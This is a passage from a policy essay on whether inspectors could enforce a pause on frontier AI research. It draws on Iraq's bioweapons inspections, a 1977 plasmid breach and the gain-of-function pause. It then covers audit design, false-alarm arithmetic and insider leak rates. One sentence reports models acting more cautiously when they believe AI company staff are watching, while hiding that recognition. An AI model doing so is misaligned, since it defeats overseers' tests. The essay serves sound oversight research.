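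In 1988 alone, Iraq imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium. It said the medium was for diagnosing patients in hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports would have lasted them almost two centuries, but the manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four or five years. Hospitals buy it in packets of up to a kilogram because it spoils soon after opening. Iraq bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and none of them held the types that hospitals use most.

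Iraq explained all this as a one-off mistake. Ordering too much by accident is plausible, but it's much less likely that the amount, packaging and types would all be wrong in ways that suit the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that inspectors found about 22 tonnes of the medium unused, which left about 17 tonnes missing.

UNSCOM used what it knew about the growth medium to decide which questions to ask. Its inspectors interviewed more than 50 Iraqis and concluded that Al Hakam was a weapons plant. They confronted Iraq with this in February 1995, and Iraq flatly denied it. In a new declaration in March, Iraq said that ten people had done a little defensive research. UNSCOM had recognised the programme, but it had no weapon, confession or production record to show a sceptical government.

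On 1 July 1995 Iraq finally admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced germs at Al Hakam, but it still denied putting them into weapons. The United Nations (1996) attributed the admission to pressure from UNSCOM's evidence. Iraq was also bargaining. In May its deputy prime minister had offered to address the biological question if the UN moved towards lifting sanctions. Both probably mattered, because sanctions gave Iraq a reason to settle with the inspectors, and the import records meant it could not do so with its old story.

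### Hussein Kamel leaves Baghdad

Iraq admitted the rest after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, left Baghdad on 7 August 1995 and received asylum in Jordan. Kamel had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what followed. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted two weeks earlier, admitted to filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents, and blamed Kamel for hiding this. Three days later an Iraqi general sent UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, to a farm that the general said belonged to Kamel. In a locked chicken house there, the inspectors found boxes containing more than half a million pages of documents, mostly on the nuclear programme but many on biological weapons, chemical weapons and missiles.

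Ekeus did not interview Kamel until 22 August. By then Kamel had little to add on the main point. According to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995), Ekeus suggested that there had been 25 biological warheads, and Kamel agreed. Kamel's departure led to more disclosure than his testimony did, because Iraq's leaders had to assume that he would tell the UN everything and wanted to confess first.

Kamel had run the concealment himself, which made him an unusual whistleblower. He also said that Iraq had destroyed all its biological weapons. UNSCOM could not confirm this because Iraq had destroyed them in secret, in breach of the Security Council's orders, and inspectors had to reconstruct how much it had made from incomplete records and buried fragments. In 1999 the United Nations reported that it still couldn't verify Iraq's account. Laboratory evidence eventually supported parts of it. In 2003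 UN inspectors took samples from two bombs that Iraq had dug up, and the anthrax DNA in them matched the strain Iraq said it had used.

### An uncertified plasmid in San Francisco

American scientists have also accepted limits on their own research, usually without inspectors. In 1976, after a voluntary pause on some gene-splicing experiments, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, issued safety rules for this work. One rule required researchers to use a certified plasmid, a small loop of DNA that can carry a foreign gene into a bacterium.

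In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a plasmid that an NIH committee had provisionally approved but the agency's director had not certified. A colleague used the same plasmid for the growth hormone gene. They had apparently broken the rules by accident, and learned of it on 1 March. On 19 March Ullrich destroyed the bacteria with the insulin gene, on the advice of his department head, William Rutter. He then repeated the work with a plasmid that NIH certified on 18 April. Rutter and another laboratory director announced the success on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

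Several people could have reported the breach. The researchers knew, and so did Rutter, who waited months to tell the university's biosafety committee. He had called NIH's deputy director about a plasmid in March, but the deputy director didn't remember the call until October. The NIH official in charge of the rules had a staff of one and usually kept no records of calls. NIH's leaders learned about the breach only when a reporter from the journal *Science* called.

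The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reports that as the story became public, scientists in the field were asking how the group had worked so fast. A Harvard group was taking considerably longer over similar experiments. Rivals are well placed to notice suspicious speed because they know how long the permitted route takes. But speed alone is weak evidence, since some laboratories are better at the work.

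The breach was easy to recognise for anyone who knew which plasmid Ullrich had used, because NIH could look the plasmid up. The researchers had destroyed the bacteria, but they admitted the violation, so nobody needed the bacteria to prove it. At a hearing on 8 November, senators questioned Rutter and NIH's director at length. NIH demanded a full report from the university and began tightening its own rules. The breach caused no serious biological harm.

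### When experts cannot agree on what is forbidden

On 17 October 2014 the US government paused funding for some "gain-of-function" research, which alters viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous. Two groups had earlier made a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets, as Akst recalled in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*, and critics feared such a virus might escape from a lab. The pause covered influenza and the viruses that cause SARS and MERS, two severe respiratory diseases. It lasted until 19 December 2017, when the government replaced it with a process for reviewing risky projects before funding them.

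The pause cut off funding for 21 studies, according to the magazine Discover, and some of the influenza and MERS work was still on hold when the pause ended. The head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security. The Department of Health and Human Services explained at the time that the government stopped ongoing work under its contracts, but only asked scientists with existing grants to stop. Privately funded laboratories could continue their work.

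Officials could notice relevant projects fairly easily, because scientists had to describe their plans when they applied for money. They had much more trouble recognising which projects the pause covered. NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects* applied the pause to work that might be "reasonably anticipated" to make one of the viruses cause worse disease or spread more easily in mammals through the air. It exempted tests on natural viruses, unless the tests could reasonably be expected to have the same effect. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, instead described the pause as covering research intended to make a virus more dangerous.

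The two tests can give different answers. Suppose a team puts part of a newly discovered bat virus into a familiar one to find out whether the new virus could infect people. The team passes the intent test because it doesn't intend to make anything more dangerous. Whether it passes the official test depends on what a reasonable virologist would have predicted, and virologists often do such experiments because they can't predict the result.

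A dispute of this kind arose over experiments in Wuhan, China. An informal NIH committee helped decide which projects the pause covered, and officials judged that the Wuhan work was not covered. Some of the hybrid coronaviruses made there later proved more infectious and harmful in mice with human genes, and critics accused officials of giving false testimony about the research. The campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained the committee's emails and described them in *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. The mouse results don't settle whether the pause should have covered the work, because an experiment can have a dangerous outcome that nobody could reasonably have anticipated. A resident inspector would have had the same difficulty, since people who knew exactly what the scientists had done still disagreed about whether the pause covered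 it.

### Which evidence settled the matter?

People provided the decisive evidence in the Soviet Union. Pasechnik persuaded Western leaders to act and told the visitors where to look, and Yeltsin and Alibekov provided confirmation. In San Francisco, the researchers' admission settled the matter after a journalist started asking questions. The evidence in Iraq was more mixed, since import records did most to establish what Al Hakam was, while Kamel's departure led to the disclosure of the weapons and documents.

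Supply records have an advantage over witnesses, because nobody has to risk their life or career to provide them. Foreign suppliers and governments also held information about Iraq's purchases that Iraq couldn't alter. But the records revealed so much because Iraq was producing germs on an industrial scale. When it restarted its biological weapons research in 1985, it had a staff of ten and bought one 150-litre tank, which hardly anyone would have noticed in a list of imports. To detect research at that stage, inspectors would have needed an informant inside the programme.

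No visit settled a case by itself, but the visits were useful because officials had to explain what was in the room, which gave inspectors claims to check. The visits also gave technical staff a chance to admit what senior officials wanted to hide, as happened with the smallpox at Koltsovo. The team that misjudged Al Hakam in 1991 still put it on the monitoring list, so UNSCOM was already watching the plant when the import figures emerged.

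The rule in the gain-of-function pause depended on predicting what an experiment would do, a problem that better evidence would not have solved. In the earlier San Francisco case, NIH could check the plasmid against a list. A research pause would be easier to enforce if more of its rules could be checked this way, although scientists might find permitted ways to do much the same work, and officials would have to keep the lists up to date.

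## Could an outsider tell prohibited AI research from permitted work?

An expert with access to a company's code, messages and computing records could probably recognise a large forbidden training run, or an AI agent with instructions to improve a training method. The legality of much of the company's other work could depend on how the rule is worded, and better access would not always show whether that work is allowed. AI Frontiers' expectation that inspectors could easily tell prohibited research from permitted work is a guess, since nobody seems to have tested it on real AI projects.

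### Work that would be easy to recognise

A large training run leaves plenty of evidence. An inspector would see one job occupying hundreds or thousands of chips for days or weeks, a huge set of training data, and code that keeps changing the model's weights and saving new copies. Serving customers also takes many chips, but it doesn't change the weights. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the number of operations would determine whether a run is allowed, and an inspector can estimate that number from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. A run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would take 1,000 H100 chips nearly two weeks.

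An agent assigned to improve a training algorithm would be about as easy to recognise, if inspectors could read its instructions. The instructions would include a goal, such as reaching the same accuracy with less computing, and the agent's records would show its experiments.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a logging system that would help inspectors tell prohibited research from permitted work. The entry for each research job would name its owner, point to its code and data, and identify the agent that started it and any further jobs it launched. An inspector who found an odd experiment could trace it to the agent and read the agent's instructions.

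### How small forbidden research can be

The size of a computing job is only a partial clue to whether it is prohibited research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined the original experiments for 36 pre-training methods and estimated that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took no more than eight H100s. Nine of the 36 methods needed hardly any operations because they were more efficient ways to do the same mathematics, so their inventors could test them without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed many chips for a short time.

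The experiments behind the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips. A single H100 could repeat all of them in about a day. The draft agreement would require approval for a training run only at 250 times that number of operations, but its research rules would still cover work like this.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the later testing at scale, which often takes far more computing. In the experiments they do cover, computing use grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, a typical innovation in 2028 would take around 1,000 H100s, which would make inspectors' job much easier. But Barnett expects researchers who are short of chips to run smaller experiments and look for ideas that need less computing, and a pause would give them strong reasons to do so.

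Inspectors might get another chance to detect a new method when somebody tries to use it. Scher suggests reviewing the code of training runs on monitored chips for relevant methods that nobody knew before the pause. A group that had invented a method on eight hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to exploit it, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors would compare the code with a list of known methods, much as the National Institutes of Health could look up a plasmid. This check would catch a method only when it was used, perhaps long after its discovery, and only on chips the authorities know about.

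### Four kinds of work that are hard to classify

Suppose engineers rewrite the software that runs a company's chatbot so that the same model gives the same answers with 30% fewer chips. An inspector would see new code and many speed tests but no training run, so the work would look like product maintenance, which a pause would allow. However, the rewrite would also reduce the chips needed to run the company's research agents and to train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems again and again.

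*How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, concedes that people would keep making such improvements even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers. An inspector could check whether the new code runs only in the system that serves customers or also in the training software. If it runs in both, the rule has to specify whether making products cheaper justifies making research cheaper too.

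Data cleaning removes duplicates, spam, private details or illegal images from the material a model learns from. The inspector would see filtering programs and samples of the data before and after. A good filter may both protect people's privacy and produce a more capable model, so the most telling evidence is how the team tests it. A team worried about privacy would count how many names and addresses remain, while a team improving a model would train small models on the cleaned data and compare their scores on programming or mathematics. An inspector should also ask why a company that is barred from training a new model needs a trillion words of cleaner data.

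Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. They might record which parts of the network become active when the model lies, then alter those parts and watch what changes. The same techniques could reveal why the model makes mistakes in algebra and how to correct them. An inspector who read the research plan often couldn't tell which kind of finding it would produce, because the researchers don't know either. It would make more sense to allow the study and then check whether the company uses the findings to make a model more capable.

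A training environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring, which developers use for reinforcement learning. A company might build 1,000 programming tasks that penalise an agent for deleting files it should leave alone, and call the project safety work. The inspector would see the tasks, the scoring code and the agent's attempts. If nearly all the reward comes from writing programs that work, the training will mostly produce a better programmer, whatever the project is called. If the agent gets full marks for stopping to ask permission, the safety label is more believable. Training a copy of the model on the tasks and testing its general ability before and after would give better evidence than the label or the code.

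An improved safety score would not by itself show that research was permitted. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues combined models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general ability, then compared it with their scores on safety tests. Many of the safety scores rose and fell with general ability, so a company could appear to make safety progress just by building a more capable model. AI Frontiers suggests a rule that would deal with this problem, under which training could continue if it improved a particular safety measure, such as resistance to manipulation, without a large gain in general capabilities.

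### Purpose, method or measured result

A government could define restricted research by its purpose, the techniques it uses, or its effect on a model. Whether a hard case counts as restricted would depend on which definition the government chose.

| Work | Rule about purpose | Rule about method | Rule about measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper serving | Permitted as product maintenance | Forbidden if it uses a new technique that also speeds up training | Permitted if only ability counts, forbidden if cost counts too |
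| Data cleaning | Permitted if it is meant to remove private or illegal material | Permitted with filters already known before the pause | Forbidden if models trained on the data become much more capable |
| Interpretability | Permitted as safety research | Usually permitted | Permitted until someone uses a finding to improve a model |
| Safety training environments | Permitted if the safety purpose is genuine | Permitted if the environments are on an approved list | Forbidden if general ability rises a lot |

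Rules about purpose are the easiest to explain but probably the hardest to enforce, because one project can have several purposes and its members may disagree about them. AI Frontiers suggests approving certain subjects for post-training, which would make purpose easier to check. But one of those subjects is formally verified code, which is software with a mathematical proof that it works as specified. A model trained to write such code would probably become better at programming in general, and so at AI research.

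Rules about method need the least guesswork, though officials would have to update the list of methods. Rules about results come closest to what a pause is for, but nobody can apply them until the work is done, a problem virologists also faced in the gain-of-function pause. Rules about purpose, method and results could be combined. A company could start a project if its purpose and methods were on approved lists, and would have to stop if a test showed a large gain in general ability.

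### A definition designed for a budget

Dean and Larsen would use the boundary to limit the share of a company's computing that goes to capabilities research, rather than ban the research. In their example, the share falls from 66% to 20%. Every few weeks, the company would publish how it had used its chips, and an outside auditor would check its account.

Dean and Larsen count computing as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models to support any of these. Data cleaning and most of the 1,000 programming tasks would therefore count. They admit that they can't define capabilities work crisply and that many cases are borderline. They think the exact line matters little as long as a company can't use its exempt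 computing to improve capabilities much.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition of capabilities work that still holds when companies rename or adjust their projects to get round it, and that lets reasonable experts largely agree on what counts. They point out that counting everything an AI company does would meet both aims but leave no room for safety research or for letting the public use the models. They therefore exempt some work and accept that the definition will wrongly count some harmless projects. If the exemptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development prove too hard to judge, they would drop those exemptions.

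This is a sensible way to run a budget, where wrongly counting a harmless project deprives the company of some computing power. Under a ban, wrongly treating that project as prohibited research could end someone's career or send them to prison. A broad definition would therefore suit decisions about which projects to register and inspect, and a narrower one decisions about punishment.

Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little computing as negligible, which is reasonable if the aim is to slow companies down for a while. But during a pause lasting years, small experiments could produce a stock of better methods that could be stolen, or used once the pause ends. Dean and Larsen's auditing rules could also miss small projects. Companies would describe perhaps 30 exempt projects in each report, chosen at random in proportion to the computing they use. A project using a tenth of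 the exempt computing would have about a 96% chance of appearing, but one using a thousandth would have only about a 3% chance.

### Rules that need less judgement

Under some rules, inspectors would not have to judge the purpose of research. The simplest rule in the AI Futures Project's collection requires companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers or leave it idle. An inspector would need to know whether a job was answering customers' requests, which is mainly a question about computer systems. The rule would also stop safety research that needs the company's chips.

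The same group suggests letting companies use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier. A model's age is easy to establish from good records, but inspectors would still have to decide whether a newer model was doing AI research or some other programming. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) says an age rule would ideally be combined with a limit on computing, because the limit slows research at once and the age rule has more effect later. Both depend on knowing what all of a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that auditors have to confirm that the computing they can see is doing what the company claims, and that the company has no computing they can't see.

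Regulators could also require companies to publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that did capabilities research under this rule would pay the whole cost and share the benefits with its competitors, so it would have less reason to do it. The AI Futures Project favors this rule because it expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and expects company staff to know much more about a project than any regulator does. It would start by allotting 5% of computing to safety research, little enough to do no great harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. Publication deters a company that wants an advantage over its rivals, but it would be dangerous in a full pause because a covert project could learn useful methods from it.

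Other proposals would prohibit less. IFP, a Washington think tank, would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Forethought, a research organisation, would limit AI's most dangerous abilities, including the ability to do AI research, and encourage useful ones. Inspectors would have fewer prohibited projects to look for, but they would have to distinguish AI research from other software work, which uses much the same skills and tools.

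Counting operations takes the least judgement, but it worked better a few years ago. According to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, pre-training made up 90–99% of the computing used in training when the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Developers now get much more of a model's ability from later training and from data that other models generate, so the size of the pre-training run is a poorer guide to what the model can do.

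### Nine violations and five hundred false alarms

Forbidden projects would probably be rare, so even good inspectors could raise mostly false alarms. Suppose they review 10,000 projects, 10 of which are forbidden, and flag 90% of the forbidden projects and 5% of the permitted ones. They would catch nine of the ten forbidden projects but also flag about 500 permitted ones, so fewer than 2% of their flags would be correct.

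Catching the tenth project would hardly change that figure. Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 8%, so describing permitted work clearly may help more than getting better at spotting violations.

A second review would remove most of the false flags if it were independent of the first. Suppose another group, as accurate as the first, examines all 509 flagged projects. It would flag about eight of the forbidden projects and 25 of the permitted ones again, so roughly a quarter of the remaining flags would be right. But the two reviews together would have missed about two of the ten forbidden projects. At four hours a project, the second review would take about 2,000 hours, or two weeks for 39 inspectors who each spend 25 hours a week on reviews.

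The two groups' mistakes would probably overlap, though. If 100 of the false alarms are borderline projects that any reviewer would flag, the second group would still flag about 120 permitted projects, and only 6% of the remaining flags would be right. Reading the same files again is therefore a poor second review. Inspectors should get different evidence, for instance by interviewing the team or training a small model on its data. If a project is borderline because the rule is vague, officials would have to clarify the rule.

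Governments might also ration second reviews. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the nuclear test ban negotiations of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests. If inspectors had seven visits for 509 equally suspicious AI projects, nine of them forbidden, they would have about a 12% chance of visiting at least one forbidden project.

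Daley argues that experts can measure false alarms and detection limits, but governments have to decide how much risk of cheating to accept. They should also decide beforehand how to respond to a flag. If 98% of flags turn up no violation, they should ask the team about a first flag and wait for better evidence before making an accusation.

### Unexplained improvement

Inspectors could also examine the models themselves for signs of forbidden research. If a company may only run its existing models, inspectors could start by checking whether the weights have changed. A computer can reduce the weights to a short code, or fingerprint, that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one of them. Inspectors don't have to understand the research to do this, but they can check only the models the company presents. The check would also miss some progress because, as Daley notes, a system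 can become more capable with the same weights, for example by using more computing on each answer.

Capability tests cover more of these changes, but an honest company might also get a better model than it expected. Scher warns that an unexplained gain can never prove a violation, partly because researchers are poor at predicting how good a model will be from what went into it.

Test results can also mislead. In August Transluce reported that models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to an AI company's employees. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows when they have recognised such a user, which makes the effect harder to detect.

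Perplexity, a more basic measure, shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next fragment a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of four, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually track the logarithm of this number, called pre-training loss.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that better measures are needed and considers perplexity a good candidate.

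Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. An inspector would hope to notice a change like this during a pause, but would have to ask for an explanation, because better algorithms, better data and more computing can all reduce loss.

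Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The history of OpenAI's models supports the first point. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and the later o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. An inspector who tracked only loss would have missed that gain.

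Perplexity figures also need expert checking. Larsen, Lifland and Westover support limiting perplexity as one part of a wider system (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). They think auditors who read the training code and data would probably notice crude manipulation, but doubt that everyone would agree on what counts as manipulation, for instance if a company changed how it divides text into fragments. Capability tests and perplexity are worth collecting together because they cover different stages of training. But both become informative only once a better model exists, which may be too late to stop the research that produced it.

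### Who is qualified to judge?

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs the same range of specialists as the development team. He argues that a team can't audit a job none of its members has done. This is probably too strict for simple rules, since a computing specialist can verify a model's age without having trained one, but it is about right for hard cases. Someone who has never built training environments may not notice that the scoring code rewards the wrong thing, just as the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse did not understand what the rust meant.

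Few people have this experience. Five large companies might need 195 inspectors, equal to about 4% of the top AI companies' technical staff. Researchers put out of work by a pause could fill some of the posts, but many would own shares in their former employers or hope to return when the pause ended. They should sell the shares before becoming inspectors and accept a waiting period like the one for senior bank examiners.

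Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none. But Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the plan to seat auditors among employees "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both are probably right. As a practical compromise, residents could gather the evidence and specialists who don't work at the site could judge the difficult projects. The specialists could review cases from several companies without being told which company each came from, although a distinctive coding style might reveal it.

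### How to test the inspectors

A blind test could measure how well experts recognise forbidden research. Several companies would supply the complete files of 300 finished projects, including plans, code, messages and experiment records. A panel would use a written rule to classify each project as forbidden or permitted, knowing how the project had turned out and whether its methods had gone into a better model. The panel might classify 60 projects as forbidden and 240 as permitted. It would then remove the outcomes and any labels that gave away the answer, and ask separate teams of former company researchers, academics and trained generalists to sort the files.

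Each team should see some projects as code alone, some with the messages added, and some with a chance to question the researchers. The results would show which evidence was worth the intrusion. Teams should also record how long each decision took and how sure they were. The panel would have to report its own disagreements, because inspectors shouldn't be blamed for misjudging a project that people who know the outcome can't agree on.

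If a team caught 54 of the 60 forbidden projects and wrongly flagged 12 of the 240 permitted ones, its detection rate would be 90% and its false-alarm rate 5%, as in the earlier example. With samples of this size, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and the true false-alarm rate from 3% to 9%. Among 10,000 projects, a 3% rate would produce about 300 false alarms and a 9% rate about 900. The test would also contain a much higher share of forbidden projects than real life, so its organisers would have to recalculate what share of flags would be correct when violations are rare.

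Nobody seems to have published a test like this. Daley comes close to asking for one. He proposes that companies, government agencies and independent scientists jointly test what monitoring systems can detect, what secrets they leak and how quickly they give warning. His precedent is a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing methods later used in the verification system for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter rounds of testing. The first round could use the archives of a company that already admits outside researchers, such as Anthropic, and could begin before a pause.

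Reporting results separately for easy and hard projects would be most useful. If inspectors recognised nearly all the large training runs but did little better than chance on data cleaning, a government could simplify a vague rule on data before hiring hundreds of people to enforce it.

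## How often do insiders expose hidden work?

Employees often help expose corporate fraud, but about two-thirds of it probably never comes to light. During a research pause, the authorities might depend on insiders to reveal a covert project at a site that no inspector visits. The chance that an insider would talk depends on how many people know, how long the work lasts and how willing each person is to speak, which is the hardest of the three to estimate.

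### Who exposes corporate fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. All had led to shareholder lawsuits between 1996 and 2004, excluding suits that looked frivolous. The researchers searched about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the alleged fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, compared with 13% each for the media and industry regulators, 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market.

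The count may understate employees' role, because a journalist's story can begin with a secret tip from an employee. It also includes only the person or organisation that started the process leading to exposure. For Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, that was the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the executive the press called the whistleblower.

Employees have an advantage over outside investigators because they come across evidence of fraud in the course of their work. But speaking up can damage their careers. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Among those whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Many said they wouldn't do it again.

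Tips matter even more in ordinary workplace fraud, where people steal from or cheat their own employer. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asked its members to describe the largest case each had recently investigated. Tips exposed 43% of the 2,402 usable cases, nearly three times the share exposed by internal audit. Employees gave 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly 24% of the frauds. The typical fraud had gone on for a year before it was detected.

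An employer usually wants to know who is stealing from it. ACFE found that whistleblowers most often told their direct supervisor first (32%). Telling a supervisor could work well against a small team that breaks a pause without its company's knowledge. It would be useless, and possibly dangerous, if the supervisor were running the project on the chief executive's orders. The 17% from large corporate frauds is a better comparison for that kind of project, since managers were usually behind those frauds.

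### The frauds that nobody found

Both figures describe only frauds that somebody exposed. The survey accepted a case only if the investigation was complete and the investigator was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud, so it could not include frauds that nobody noticed. Suppose there are 1,000 frauds and investigators find 100 of them, 43 through tips. Tips then account for 43% of the known frauds but exposed only 4.3% of all frauds.

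In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in the Enron scandal to estimate how many corporate frauds go undetected. The firm had audited about a fifth of large listed American companies, which then had to hire new auditors. Those auditors had good reason to look hard for old problems, as did journalists and investors. The economists counted only frauds that had begun before the scandal, when no company could have known that the extra scrutiny was coming.

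If Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, any extra fraud discovered among them must have come from closer scrutiny. For example, if fraud came to light at 9% of Andersen's former clients and 3% of other companies, normal scrutiny would be catching at most a third of it. From the real data, the economists estimate that 33% of frauds come to light in normal times, with a plausible range of 24% to 45%. They also estimate that 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year.

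The true detection rate could be lower, because even the scrutiny after Enron probably missed some frauds. It could be higher if Andersen's clients were more dishonest than average, but earlier research found little difference between them and other companies.

If a third of frauds come out and employees expose 17% of those, employees expose only about 6% of all fraud at large companies. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different samples. A fraud may also need only a few people in a finance department, whereas a serious AI project would probably need more. Even so, the estimate gives some reason to doubt that an insider will always expose hidden work.

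### A formula for leaks

A simple formula shows what that idea depends on:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt)

If N people know a secret and each has probability p of revealing it in a given year, each keeps quiet for that year with probability 1 − p. If they all decide independently, the chance that everyone keeps quiet for t years is (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance that at least one person reveals the secret is therefore P = 1 − (1 − p)^(Nt).

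Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated p from three American secrets that insiders had exposed: the National Security Agency's PRISM programme, which collected internet users' data; the Tuskegee study, in which health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and unreliable forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards from the number of people involved and the years until exposure. For PRISM he used 30,000 people and six years, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. For the FBI, 500 people and six years give about 2.5 in 10,000, some 60 times as high.

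The choice between those figures makes an enormous difference to how long a group could keep a secret.

| People who know | Years | Each person's yearly chance of talking | Chance that someone talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 4 in a million (PRISM) | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.5 in 10,000 (FBI) | 71% |
| 200 | 1 | 1% | 87% |
| 200 | 1 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 20 | 1 | 1% | 18% |
| 20 | 5 | 1% | 63% |

Grimes's slightly different formula also gives 2% for the first row, but only about 58% for 200 people with a 1% chance each, because it caps expected leaks at one a year, however many people know. He made a separate mistake with groups that shrink over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noticed in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that some of his curves showed the chance of exposure by a given date falling as the date got later, which is impossible. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*,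 and his results for groups of constant size still stand.

His estimates of p have bigger problems. For the PRISM case, he counted the agency's entire staff of 30,000, but Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggested that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If it was 300, p rises a hundredfold to about 4 in 10,000, and the chance in the table's first row goes from 2% to 87%. Grimes overcounted on purpose, to get the lowest believable value of p.

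But the value isn't a true minimum, because he used only secrets that came out. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that nobody can count the secrets people have kept. Including them would lower p by an unknown amount. Another error makes p too low, and there is no way to tell which error is larger.

Hagen also objects that a leak often changes nothing. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, said the company was giving the National Security Agency access to vast amounts of data. Two agency employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also revealed relevant information. Little happened until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013. The Tuskegee study continued even though its researchers were publishing their results in medical journals, and Peter Buxtun tried several times to stop it before the press took up his story in 1972.

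For a research pause, then, p should be the chance that a given person talks and the authorities take the report seriously. If they act on one report in four instead of every report, the chance of exposing a 200-person project in a year falls from 87% to 39%.

### When people keep quiet together

The formula treats each person's decision to talk as independent, but the leaders of a covert project would try hard to make sure it wasn't, probably beginning by choosing people they trusted. Suppose half of all covert projects have completely loyal staff who never talk, while in the other half each person has a 2% chance of talking each year. The average is still 1%. But with 200 people on each project, nearly all the projects in the second half would leak within a year, so about 49% of all projects would be exposed instead of 87%.

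Loyalty may also grow as a project continues, because people with doubts tend to leave. A team that has kept its secret for three years is probably better at secrecy than a new one, so using the same p for every year may overstate the risk of a leak in later years.

Leaders can also keep staff in separate groups. If 200 people work on a project but only 20 know that it is illegal, N is 20, and the chance of a leak in a year falls to 18% if each of them has a 1% chance of leaking. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak, and most of them did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The American public found out about the project when the United States bombed Hiroshima, but the Soviet government knew much earlier because its intelligence services had several informants inside. A government checking on a rival during a pause might also learn more from its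 spies than from people who go to the press.

Hiding the nature of the work from AI researchers would be harder in one respect, because they would all know that some research was illegal during a pause. Someone asked to improve a training method would probably wonder why. Hiding it from people who clean data or maintain chips would be easier, since their work would look much the same on a lawful project.

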